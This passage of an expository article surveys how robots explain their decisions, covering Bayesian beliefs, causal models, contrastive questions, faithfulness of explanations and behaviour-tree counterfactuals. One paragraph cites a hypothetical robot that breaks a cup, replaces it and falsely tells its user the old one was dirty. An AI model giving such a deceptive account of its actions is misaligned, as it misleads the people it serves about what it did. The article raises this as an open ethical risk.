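# Explaining robot decisions by inferring the hidden causes of internal states

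## Internal states, hidden causes and explanations

A robot's internal state is the set of values inside it that its next action depends on. In some robots, these values have names that a person can read, such as a goal, a battery level or the probability that a door is open. In others, they are activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. Explaining a decision means tracing it to the internal state that produced it, and then to the causes of that state, such as a sensor reading, an earlier action, a line of code or a network's training data. Many of these causes are hidden (or latent), which means that people don't observe them directly and have to infer them from their effects.

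*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a standard description of a robot that can only partially observe its world. It splits the robot into a state estimator and a policy. The state estimator keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and the policy picks an action using only that belief. The robot acts on its belief about a corridor even if the belief is wrong, so an explanation of what it did has to refer to that belief.

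Some robots maintain an explicit belief and update it after every observation. The planner in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) does this while steering a robot through crowds to intercept a target. Other robots, such as the one in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), judge each two-second video clip on its own and carry no belief over to the next.

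### The blocked corridor

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel down a corridor that is sometimes blocked. Before looking, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to a blockage (the prior). Its camera software then returns either "blocked" or "clear", and is right 90% of the time whether or not the corridor is blocked. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of a blockage after a reading. It multiplies the prior by the probability of getting that reading if the corridor is blocked, then divides by the total probability of getting that reading.

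After "blocked": (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

After "clear": (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

The robot takes a detour because the probability that the corridor is blocked is 0.69; at 0.03 it would have gone straight on. The probability is well below the sensor's accuracy of 0.9 because clear corridors are four times as common as blocked ones. Clear corridors misread as blocked therefore account for 0.08 of the 0.26 probability of a "blocked" reading. Robotics courses teach the same calculation with a door. In the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, the probability that the door is open is 0.75 after one camera reading.

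Later readings update the belief in the same way, if each depends only on the true state of the corridor and not on the other readings. Slides from a University of Washington robotics course make this assumption and show a second reading lowering the belief in an open door from 0.67 to 0.625. In the corridor, every "blocked" multiplies the odds of a blockage by nine and every "clear" divides them by nine, so the sequence "blocked, clear, blocked" ends at 0.69, the same as a single "blocked". Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief contains everything in the robot's past that bears on the current state of the world. The robot can therefore choose its actions from the belief alone, but someone who wants to know which reading tipped the decision also needs a log, because quite different histories can produce the same belief.

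### Why the causes stay hidden

Sensor noise is the obvious reason. A belief of 0.69 leaves a 0.31 chance that the corridor was clear and the camera was wrong, and the robot's internal state is the same in both cases. The office robot considered by Kaelbling and colleagues has similar problems. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner to it, and when it tries to move, it may go too far or not move at all.

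Even a perfect sensor covers only part of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A robot starts with equal belief that it is in each of those three squares. It moves east, with a 10% chance of slipping the other way, and does not see the goal. Its beliefs for the three squares are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot saw the same blank square each time. Its beliefs changed because of its past moves and its failure to see the goal, neither of which appears in the current camera image.

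Robots with learned controllers add a different difficulty, because training sets millions of unlabelled parameters in a neural network. The network may well contain something that works like "corridor blocked, 0.69", but no variable has that name. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes the reasons behind such behaviour as simply not accessible. That is a little too strong, because researchers can train probes, small models that read a property from a network's activations, though they must then infer what the internal state means.

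### Who infers what

Three parties draw inferences about the corridor, and it is easy to run them together.

The robot infers what caused its observations. It has a reading and wants the state of the corridor, and Bayes' rule takes it from one to the other. (In active inference the same step takes the form of minimising a quantity called free energy.)

The engineer infers what caused the robot's internal state. If the robot's belief stood at 0.69, the cause could be a trolley in the way, a smear on the lens, or a prior that somebody set too high. Even if the cause was a smear, the robot may have calculated its belief without error.

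Users usually infer why a robot acted from its movement and a mental model, a rough idea of how the robot works. People are not very good at this. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, showed participants a video in which someone moved a ball while a curtain hung in front of a robot, and used eye-tracking to see where they expected the robot to point. With a transparent curtain, the predictions were close to chance, though only ten people gave a usable eye movement. When the robot's eyesight differed from a human's, 26% of predictions were right on the first trial and 69% on the fifth, so watching the robot helps. The mismatch between what a robot can perceive and what people think it can perceive is called the perceptual belief problem. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) treats it as a known difficulty in social robotics.

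An explanation is meant to give the user the kind of knowledge an engineer has about the robot. To produce one unaided, the robot has to analyze itself as an engineer would, which is a different task from estimating the state of a corridor.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

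Association concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. The belief of 0.69 is an association because it is the probability of a blockage given that the camera returned "blocked".

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets x. Suppose an engineer types "blocked" into the robot's memory in place of the real reading. The robot still computes 0.69 and detours, but the probability that the corridor is blocked stays at 0.2 because the edit doesn't change what is in the corridor. Seeing a reading and setting it therefore give different answers, which matters when someone uses a log to infer causes. If deliveries with a detour tend to arrive late, the detour may cause the delay, or busy hours may cause both. If busy hours are the only common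 cause, the engineer can compare deliveries with and without detours separately for busy and quiet hours, then average the two results, weighted by how common each period is. The engineer has to assume that there are no other common causes, because the log cannot confirm it.

Counterfactuals concern a particular event that has already happened. Pearl's notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was x′ and the outcome was y′. For a robot that read "blocked" and detoured, one such question is whether it would have gone straight on had it read "clear". It would have, at a belief of 0.03. Pearl holds that experiments alone cannot settle such questions, since nobody can treat a patient and then re-run the same patient untreated. An engineer with a complete log of a robot's software can often restore the state, change one reading and run the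 decision again, but cannot re-run the physical event. Whether the robot would have detoured had the corridor itself been clear depends on whether the camera would have erred on that occasion, so answering that question requires a model of the camera's errors.

### "Why this and not that?"

People who ask for an explanation rarely want the whole causal history. Miller (2017) reviews work in philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people who ask them want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The thing that happened is called the fact, and the alternative, which the questioner often leaves unspoken, is called the foil.

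What counts as an answer depends on the foil. The camera reading explains why the robot detoured rather than went straight on, but not why it detoured rather than waited, because a blocked corridor is a reason both to detour and to wait. A deadline, or whatever penalty the robot assigns to waiting, explains that choice. A questioner may also contrast two events that both happened. If the robot went straight on yesterday and detoured today, the questioner wants to know what changed. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls this a congruent question and answers it by comparing the two situations.

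A foil is an alternative outcome (going straight on), while the counterfactual behind a causal claim is an alternative cause (a reading of "clear"). A good answer links the two, and it can be short because it only has to include the difference between fact and foil. It can leave out the map, the motors and the parcel, although they also helped to cause the detour. Printing the full causal chain would be what Miller calls causal attribution, and most users could do little with it.

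Reviewers disagree about where why-questions belong on Pearl's levels. Miller puts them all at the counterfactual level. Marfil and colleagues put "Why am I going to do it?" under intervention and reserve the counterfactual level for questions such as "Why did I do this instead of that?" If every why-question implies a contrast with an alternative, Miller's placement seems right. But Marfil and colleagues' placement fits what many robots can do today, because a planner can cite its goal and the conditions for its next step without simulating any alternative.

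### Plausible and faithful explanations

An answer can have the right form and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Suppose the delivery robot also has a rule that makes it take the detour between noon and two, whatever the camera shows. At half past twelve the camera returns "blocked", and the robot detours and reports that the corridor looked blocked. The corridor did look blocked, and any user would accept the answer, but the rule caused the detour. A plausible account of one's own action that misses the real cause is called a confabulation.

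One can test whether a reading caused a robot's detour by changing the reading to "clear" and seeing whether the robot detours anyway. Asking people whether the explanation sounds right is not an adequate test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge that would already understand the system and need no explanation. Measuring whether users perform better with explanations is also inadequate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

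An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so loses something, which makes it more useful to ask how faithful it is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires at minimum that a check of faithfulness be able to fail, which seems hard to dispute. In practice, this means comparing what the explanation predicts with what the model does when someone intervenes on it.

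Some vision-language-action models (neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements) write out their reasoning before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that such text can improve performance without being faithful. Their example is a car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree. If the tree was the cause, deleting it from the image should keep the car in its lane. They also prove that a faithful policy yields consistent reasoning but that the reverse does not hold, because the text, scene and action can all agree even when the action comes from a route that bypasses the text.

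*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how loosely a robot arm's written reasoning can be connected to its movements. When the reasoning called for a grasp or a release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not move detectably in the rest. The opposite movements are stronger evidence of a disconnect than the cases without detectable movement, since an arm still travelling towards an object has no need to close its fingers yet. In a further test on 100 episodes, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish in its place and 91% with no reasoning, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

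Written reasoning can influence what some models do. When Karnik and colleagues ran similar tests on a driving model, correcting the text alone cut collisions on 300 difficult scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. The faithfulness of written reasoning therefore has to be established separately for each model.

### What an explainable robot needs

Much of the thinking about explanation developed around classifiers, systems that assign a label to an input. Explaining a classifier's output typically means identifying the features behind it, such as the stripes that led it to label an image a zebra. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, call this data-driven explanation and contrast it with the goal-driven explanation that a robot should give the people around it. In their example, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator.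 The user may not even know what the robot is doing, a problem that rarely arises with a classifier because its task is already clear. If the user asks why, the robot could give a good answer by stating either the cause (your brother drank the cold one this morning) or the purpose (so that you can have a cold drink later).

Robots also make decisions in sequence. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) note in *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* that a robot may have to explain itself by referring to earlier decisions and states, under noisy observations and uncertain outcomes, and that it should be able to convey that its belief may be mistaken. Unlike a classifier that only labels images, a robot also affects what it observes through its actions. The delivery robot may never find out whether the corridor was blocked once it has taken the detour, and a robot may turn its camera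 for a second look to gather information.

Sakai and Nagai define an explanation by its effect. It is the information which, added to the user's picture of the situation, would lead the user's own planning to the plan the robot is following. Reciting the plan does not count. For the corridor, "the camera reported a blockage" does the job for anyone who knows the building. The definition gives rise to four requirements:

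- The robot makes its decisions in terms that people can interpret, preferably terms it has learned for itself. "Corridor blocked" qualifies and a vector of activations does not.
- It estimates how the user sees the situation and how the user would plan. A visitor may not know that a detour exists.
- It works out which information would close the gap between the user's expectation and its own plan, and leaves out the rest.
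- It puts that information into words or images that suit the user.

In 2021 they found plenty of work on picking out the important information, but no model that was good at estimating what a person has in mind.

The list does not include faithfulness, so a false statement that led the user to expect the detour would satisfy the definition as well as a true one. Sakai and Nagai treat this danger as an open ethical question and give the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a replacement and explains that the old one was dirty.

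## Tracing decisions through explicit rules and needs

A robot that stores its beliefs, rules and goals as readable symbols can explain why it took an action by tracing its recorded steps backwards. The explanation uses the same records the robot used to decide, so it is more likely to be faithful than an account composed afterwards.

### Beliefs as logical statements

Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, built this ability into a Baxter, a two-armed robot that stacks blocks and toys on a table. Its knowledge is a logic program in which each statement can be true, false or unknown. The program contains three kinds of axiom:

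- A causal law gives the effect of an action. Putting A down on B causes A to be on B.
- A state constraint links facts that hold at the same time. If B is below A, then A is above B.
- An executability condition rules out an action. The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another.

The program also contains a history of what the robot observed and did at each time step. A solver uses the axioms and this history to compute an answer set, a consistent collection of statements that serves as the robot's beliefs. Some axioms are defaults, such as the assumption that a large object on a small one is unstable. The robot can drop a conclusion drawn from a default when it learns of an exception.

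To explain a belief, or an action it did not take, the robot builds a proof tree:

1. It finds every axiom whose conclusion matches the belief or action.
2. It fills in the axiom's conditions with the actual objects and checks whether the answer set supports them.
3. For each axiom that passes, it adds a branch containing those conditions.
4. It treats the conditions as the next beliefs to explain, and repeats the search until no further axiom applies.

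In one example, a user asks why the robot did not pick up a purple cube at step 3. An executability condition ruled this out because the purple cube was below a blue one. That relation followed from the blue cube being on top of the purple one, which is traced to the robot putting it there at step 2, where the branch ends.

Other branches of the same tree are circular. For example, the purple cube is below the blue one because the blue one is above it, and the blue one is above because the purple one is below. The logic is valid but useless as an explanation, so it matters how the robot picks a branch. In a longer account of the system by Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, the robot picks one at random. In the version Mota and Sridharan describe in *Answer me this*, it gives the shortest answer.

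### A conversation about blocks

In another example from the 2020 paper, a simulated robot has to get a pitcher onto a red block. It moves a green can to the table, puts the white block that was under the can on top of it, and then places the pitcher.

A user asks a robot why it picked up the can first. The robot answers that it had to pick up the white block, which was below the can. To find this answer, it looks for a later action that some condition would have blocked, and checks that picking up the can removed that condition. The user then asks why the robot did not pick up the can at step 5, and it replies that the white block was on the can. When the user asks why it believed that, the robot replies that it had put the block there. It can give this last answer only if it has the causal law about putting things down.

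The answer about step 5 is true but incomplete. The robot was already holding the pitcher, and another axiom forbids picking anything up with a full hand, so it could not have taken the can even if the white block had been elsewhere. Tracing finds a condition that ruled the action out, but doesn't check whether removing that condition would have changed anything. That check requires searching through alternatives, as *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) does over a robot's stored memory.

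Users also ask ambiguous questions. In *Answer me this*, if someone asks why the robot picked up "the yellow object" when there are two, the robot asks whether they mean the cylinder or the block. It prioritizes clarifying questions that leave the fewest candidates and mention the fewest attributes. To break ties, it ranks attributes by how readily people use them and how well it can detect them.

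### Learning the missing axioms

Designers rarely write down every rule, and a missing rule leaves a gap in both the robot's plan and its explanation. The Baxter detects a missing rule when an action doesn't turn out as expected. If an expected effect fails to appear, the missing rule is probably an executability condition; if an unexpected effect appears, it is probably a causal law.

The robot then simulates the action from different starting states. For each state, it records the facts involving the relevant objects and anything that went wrong. It uses these examples to build a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that sorts the examples by outcome. In the system described by Mota and colleagues, a branch becomes a candidate axiom if at least 95% of the examples at its end agree and at least 5% of the examples support it. Candidates must also hold on examples the robot has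 not yet used. An axiom that the robot neither uses nor relearns loses strength over time until the robot deletes it.

To test the learning algorithm, the researchers removed five axioms and ran it 20 times. Counting only exact matches, 69.2% of the axioms it learned were correct, and it recovered 78.3% of the missing ones. Many of the errors were correct rules with an unnecessary condition, such as the rule that an object leaves the robot's hand when the robot puts it down, provided the robot is not holding something else. If these count as correct, the figures rise to 96% and 95.1%.

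Mota and colleagues then measured how the learned axioms affect explanations. They set up 40 arrangements of real objects with five goals each, and asked the robot four questions about each of the 200 plans. They compared the statements in each answer with those in an expected answer they had prepared partly by hand. Precision is the share of the robot's statements that were in the expected answer, and recall is the share of the expected statements that the robot gave.

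| Question | Precision without learned axioms | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the plan | 79% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Why this action? | 76% | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| Why not that action? | 97% | 97% | 64% | 100% |
| Why this belief? | 97% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

Results were similar for another 800 questions about simulated scenes and in the smaller experiment in the 2020 paper. Recall improved most for actions the robot did not take. This makes sense because the answer to a "why not" question is usually an executability condition, and three of the five deleted axioms were executability conditions.

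The first row is odd because describing a plan only means listing its actions, which the robot should be able to do without the deleted axioms. The robot was most likely describing bad plans accurately, since 49% of its plans for real scenes were incorrect without the learned axioms and none were with them. If so, it lost points for faithfully reporting wrong decisions. The score measures whether the robot reasons and answers as its designers expect, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

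### From needs to actions

The Baxter acts on goals that people give it. A companion robot in a home may also act on its own initiative, and its user may then see no reason for what it does. In *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022) gave a humanoid Pepper robot five needs: certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment. The robot also tracks two of the user's needs, contact and rest. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows steadily and can jump in response to events. For instance, detecting a person raises the need for social contact.

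The robot tries to reduce its needs by choosing a strategy, such as greeting the user or charging its battery. Each strategy stands for an intention. The robot lists the sequences of strategies that would fit into a set period and predicts where each plan P would leave the needs:

n_P = n₀ + Σ (i_S + t_S · g)

Here n₀ is the current level of the needs, i_S is the expected effect of strategy S on them, t_S is how long S takes, and g is how fast the needs grow. The robot squares each predicted need, weights it by importance, and sums the results. It then starts the first strategy in the plan with the lowest total.

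Suppose a robot's need for social contact is 0.8 and its need for energy is 0.4, with equal weights and negligible growth. A greeting that lowers the need for social contact by 0.5 brings the sum of the squared needs to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Charging that removes the whole need for energy brings it to 0.8² + 0² = 0.64. Squaring makes the largest need count most. The robot greets the user because that leaves the lower total.

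The chosen strategy selects actions through a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly. In the tree for making contact, the robot checks whether it is close to the user and drives nearer if not. Once close, it seeks eye contact.

At each choice the robot saves a "decision snapshot" with the strategy and the level of every need at that moment. An episodic memory, which groups events and actions into episodes, supplies the action now under way. The robot uses different parts of this record for different questions:

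- If the user asks what it is doing, it names the action, such as driving to the charging station. If the user wants to know more, it adds the intention.
- If the user asks why, it names the intention, such as making contact. If the user wants to know more, it adds a need and whether that need was "high", "medium" or merely "existent".

*Towards Self-Explaining Social Robots*, an earlier design by Stange, Buschmeier and colleagues, illustrates why naming a need may not be enough to explain an action. In its example, a robot drives to the balcony to charge its battery from sunlight. If the robot says only that it wants to recharge, an owner who doesn't know about its solar panel will be more puzzled than before. The robot also has to explain the belief that connects the need to the action, which is that it can charge from the sunlight on the balcony.

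The 2022 robot's explanations can also be slightly unfaithful. When the robot cites a need, it picks the one that the strategy generally affects most. For example, greeting someone serves both social contact and certainty. If greeting has a larger listed effect on social contact, the robot will cite social contact even when certainty decided the choice. The snapshot and the weights contain enough information to calculate which need made the difference, but the robot does not do this.

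### What happened when people asked

Stange and colleagues tested the robot with 12 people, one of whom had to stop because of a system failure. The other 11 each spent about seven minutes with it in a laboratory living room. The experimenters asked them to find out what the robot was doing and why, and told them they could ask it. The robot chose its own behaviour, but the experimenters signalled to it that a person had arrived and, later, that its energy had dropped.

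The robot received 29 requests for an explanation. It correctly handled 16 (seven "what" questions, eight "why" questions and one request to elaborate) and failed to recognise the other 13. For nine of the 16, it had no current action or strategy on record, so it replied that it was doing nothing or pursuing no goal. The other seven answers were informative.

Many of the questions were about a moment when the robot drove away from the user. The dialogue software had triggered this movement directly, bypassing the system of needs and strategies, so the robot's model of itself did not include it. Stange and colleagues count the "doing nothing" replies as correct, and the replies did match the robot's records, but they were hardly accurate about the movement that had puzzled people.

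On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, participants rated the explanations 5.27 for being understandable, but only 4.09 for justifying the behaviour and 4.0 for helping them see why the robot behaved as it did. With 11 people and no comparison group, these ratings are weak evidence, but they fit the log, where the sentences were clear but often did not contain the reason. Stange and colleagues propose linking every behaviour, including reactive ones, to the event that caused it, and searching past episodes when nothing is under way.

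Waiting for a question also requires speech recognition, which worked poorly on this robot. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that predicts which of its actions will surprise a user and explains them beforehand. For example, before driving to the dishwasher, it explains that it believes the door is closed and intends to open it.

### A robot that thinks aloud

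In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) had a Pepper robot speak its reasoning aloud as it made decisions. The robot and a human partner set a lunch table according to rules of etiquette stored in the robot's memory. The robot reasons using ACT-R, software that models human thought as a set of if-then rules.

In one trial, the partner asks for the napkin to go on the fork. The robot repeats the request to itself, asks itself what etiquette requires, and finds that the napkin belongs on the plate. It objects aloud and asks whether the partner really wants this. When the partner says yes, it complies. The program also receives each sentence the robot says to itself as heard input, and the rules use that input to retrieve the next step.

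The speech is therefore part of the decision process, which is a reason to expect it to be more faithful than the written reasoning of the robot arm that Karnik and colleagues tested. That arm performed about as well when its reasoning was replaced with gibberish. Pipitone and Chella did not run the equivalent test of altering a sentence to see whether the action changed.

The experiment had 30 trials with inner speech and 30 without, all with the same participant. Two thirds of the trials in each set contained a conflict, such as a breach of etiquette, a request for something already on the table or a faulty part. After each trial, the participant reported, as true or false, whether the robot's decision process was traceable, meaning that they believed its behaviour could be reproduced. They judged 28 trials with inner speech traceable, against 12 without it. The robot succeeded in 26 trials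 with inner speech and 18 without. With inner speech, it took an average of 59 seconds to begin the action, compared with 4 seconds without.

One person's sense of having followed a decision measures plausibility, and it may also depend on how well the trial went. When the participant asked for a fork that was already on the table, the silent robot stopped and said why it could not act, yet the trial still counted as untraceable. A simpler explanation than self-talk for the difference in successes is that the talking robot could ask the partner what to do about a conflict, while the silent one stopped or broke the rule.

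In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021), Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues found that people's trust rose after they worked with the talking robot, but the study had no comparison group, so familiarity alone could explain the rise. They added a control group in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (2023). *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025) applies inner speech to dietary advice, and *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) combines it with a lasting memory.

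### Where the trace stops

A robot can only trace a decision to causes for which it has symbols. Pepper had none for its reactive retreat from the user. Pipitone and Chella's robot could not acquire new symbols, because its designers fixed its knowledge in advance. The Baxter can learn new axioms, but it builds them from terms it already has, such as "below" and "in hand". If dirt on a lens made a clear corridor look blocked, a robot with no symbol for dirt would report a blocked corridor. Mota and colleagues also exclude mechanical failures from axiom learning because they assume such failures are rare, so a worn gripper would not lead to a new rule.

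A robot can sometimes use logic to infer a cause that nobody recorded. In *Mixed Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Planning and Explanation Generation in Robotics* (2015), a robot waiter explains an unexpected outcome by inferring that someone else acted without the robot noticing, but it can only propose kinds of action that its program contains. Better wording does not remove this limit. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a language model phrases the explanations, but their content comes from a memory organised by a formal vocabulary, so any cause missing from the vocabulary is also missing from the memory.

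The other weak point is the step from sensor data to symbols. When the Baxter's vision software assigns an observation a high probability, for instance 0.9 or more, the logic program stores it as certain. In the corridor example, one "blocked" reading gives a belief of 0.69, which is below that threshold. Two in a row give 0.95, so the robot would record the corridor as blocked and keep no record of the 5% chance that it was clear.

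Mota and colleagues report an error rate of about 15% for recognising spatial relations. A proof tree often ends in an observation, such as "I observed the green can on the white block", and the robot would give that answer even if the camera was wrong. The answer would be faithful, because the stored observation did produce the decision, but it could mislead the user about where the can is.

If an unreliable gripper sensor leaves it unknown whether the robot is holding a book, an axiom in the logic stops the robot from trying to put the book down until it knows. Later observations can also overturn earlier conclusions. Neither safeguard helps when the vision software reports something false with high confidence and no later observation contradicts it.

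## Causal models that answer "why this and not that"

The Baxter robot explained that it had not picked up a can because a white block was on top of it. But the robot's hand was also full, so it still could not have picked up the can if the block had been moved. To catch an error like this, a robot needs a model that it can rerun with one condition changed.

### A causal model of the corridor

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes. Variables whose causes lie outside the model have probabilities instead. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph, which must not contain loops. The delivery robot's model needs five variables:

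- Corridor: blocked with probability 0.2, otherwise clear.
- Camera error: present with probability 0.1.
- Reading: the true state of the corridor if there is no error, the opposite if there is.
- Belief in a blockage: 0.69 after "blocked", 0.03 after "clear".
- Action: detour if the belief is above 0.5, otherwise straight on.

The robot's log holds the reading, the belief and the action. The corridor and the camera error are hidden.

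Suppose the robot read "blocked" and detoured, and a manager asks whether it would have gone straight on had the corridor been clear. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden variables from what happened. By the earlier calculation, there is a 0.69 chance that the corridor was blocked and the camera was right, and a 0.31 chance that the corridor was clear and the camera was wrong.
2. Set the corridor to clear and leave the camera error as inferred.
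3. Predict again. Without an error, the camera reads "clear" and the robot goes straight on. With an error, it reads "blocked" and the robot detours.

The robot would have gone straight on with probability 0.69. Skipping the first step would give 0.9, the figure for clear corridors in general. The lower figure is right for this delivery because a "blocked" reading is evidence of a camera error, and raises the probability of an error from 0.1 to 0.31.

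The answer also depends on how the camera fails. A second camera might, on any one delivery, have an 80% chance of working, a 10% chance of sticking on "blocked" and a 10% chance of sticking on "clear". Like the first camera, it is right 90% of the time in either kind of corridor, so an engineer who took one reading per delivery could not tell the two apart, even by placing the obstacles. Yet the answer to the manager's question drops from 0.69 to 0.62. If someone then finds that the corridor was clear and asks what the robot would have done had it been blocked, the two models give opposite answers. Under the first, the error would have turned "blocked" into "clear" and sent the robot straight at the obstacle, while under the second, the camera would still have been stuck on "blocked" and the robot would have taken the detour.

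An engineer can read the equations for belief and action from the robot's code, but has to get the equations for the camera and the corridor from data, a simulator or an assumption. The methods below differ mainly in where their equations come from.

### Building the model from a behaviour tree

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), Love, Andriella and Alenyà take most of the causal model from the behaviour tree that already controls the robot. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick enters the top of the tree and passes down to the conditions and actions. Each node the tick reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". Sequence and fallback nodes both run their children from left to right, a sequence node for as long as they succeed and a fallback node for as long as they fail.

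A tree for the corridor could have a fallback node at the top. Its first child is a sequence that checks whether the belief in a blockage is at most 0.5 and, if so, drives straight on. Its second child is the detour. When the belief is 0.69, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to the detour.

An algorithm converts the tree into a causal graph:

1. It creates one variable for whether each node ran and another for what the node returned. Action nodes also get a variable for the decision they made.
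2. It adds arrows that follow from the structure of the tree. A first child runs if its parent runs. Whether a later child runs depends on what the sibling to its left returned, and what a parent returns depends on its children.
3. It adds arrows from knowledge that the designer supplies. This consists of the state variables that each condition or action reads, those that each action can change, and a causal model of the state itself (here, that the reading affects the belief).
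4. It makes new copies of the state variables for successive stages of the tick. Without them, a variable that an action both reads and changes would appear to cause itself.

The program can run each action's own code on altered inputs and check the resulting decision, so nobody has to write an equation for the action.

While the robot works, an episodic memory records every change to the state variables, along with what each node returned and which action it chose. Each time step is the execution of one node. To answer a question about an earlier moment, the program replays the changes up to that moment to recover every variable's value.

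The program requires a formal question, stated as a fact and a foil about the same variable. For "Why didn't you go straight on?", the fact is that the node for driving straight on did not run, and the foil is that it did. The program keeps only the variables that could have influenced that node. It changes them one at a time, recomputes everything downstream, and records each change that makes the foil true. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit. It returns every explanation of the smallest size that works.

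For the corridor, the search finds three reasons: the check failed, the belief was 0.69, and the camera read "blocked". Earlier methods for behaviour trees mostly explained an action by naming the part of the tree above it. This search can do that too, and it also lets the user ask follow-up questions, such as why the camera read "blocked". The answers can include causes from earlier ticks, because each tick starts with the values the previous one left.

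The search also helps with the robot that detours between noon and two whatever its camera shows. At half past twelve, the camera also read "blocked". Either the lunchtime rule or the reading would have triggered a detour on its own, so the search returns the time and the reading together. This correctly describes what would have had to change to prevent the detour, but not which of the two caused it. The recorded trace can show the cause because it includes which nodes ran.

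### What the behaviour-tree tests found

Love, Andriella and Alenyà checked the explanations by running a tree from a default starting state, changing one variable, and running it again. They then asked why the two runs first diverged and looked for the changed variable among the reasons. They did this 1,800 times with randomly generated trees. The change made no difference to the robot's behaviour in 1,094 cases, and in the other 706 the search always found the changed variable.

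The researchers repeated the test on a simulated memory exercise, in which a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols and the person repeats it. The tree had 33 nodes and the state 26 variables, which produced a causal graph with 177 nodes and 406 arrows. They altered the simulated person's attention, memory, reaction speed or frustration. Behaviour changed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the search found the cause in all 196.

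The perfect score is unsurprising because the search tries every single change, using the same functions that produced the behaviour. The test confirms that the program works as designed, but it can't show whether a designer's causal model of a real person is right. It also counts a success whenever the true cause appears in the list of explanations, even though that list held 18 explanations on average, and as many as 38, when the simulated person had no memory.

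The researchers report that the method runs in real time and was faster and more accurate than a language model prompted to explain the tree. Its speed depends on how many variables lie upstream of the question and how many must change together. A graph with 177 nodes has about 15,000 pairs to try, even if each variable has only one alternative value.

The main restriction is that the tree and the state must be deterministic. The method therefore cannot produce the corridor example's answer of 0.69, because it cannot represent an error that may or may not have occurred. Love and colleagues described in 2026 how they plan to extend it to uncertain beliefs. They say that a robot that chose a path because it was more confident that path was clear should cite its confidence. It should also present its beliefs as beliefs, for example by telling a user "I thought you were frustrated", and hedge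 its counterfactuals, as in "you most likely would have been happier" with the pizza. They suggest replacing fixed equations with probabilities learned in simulation, but acknowledge that estimating those probabilities correctly is itself a problem.

Users do not ask questions in formal notation, so the same group is also adding language models to match each question to an explanation module and to put the finished explanation into ordinary words. In a simulated home-assistance domain, a language model chose the right module for 99.4% of the questions. The causal model still supplies the content of the explanation. Love and colleagues find this more accurate than leaving the whole explanation to a language model.

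### Learning the model from simulated attempts

In *Why Did I Fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) use simulation to learn a model of whether a cube will stay where the robot drops it, which a behaviour tree has no equation for. The model is a causal Bayesian network, a graph of causes in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes.

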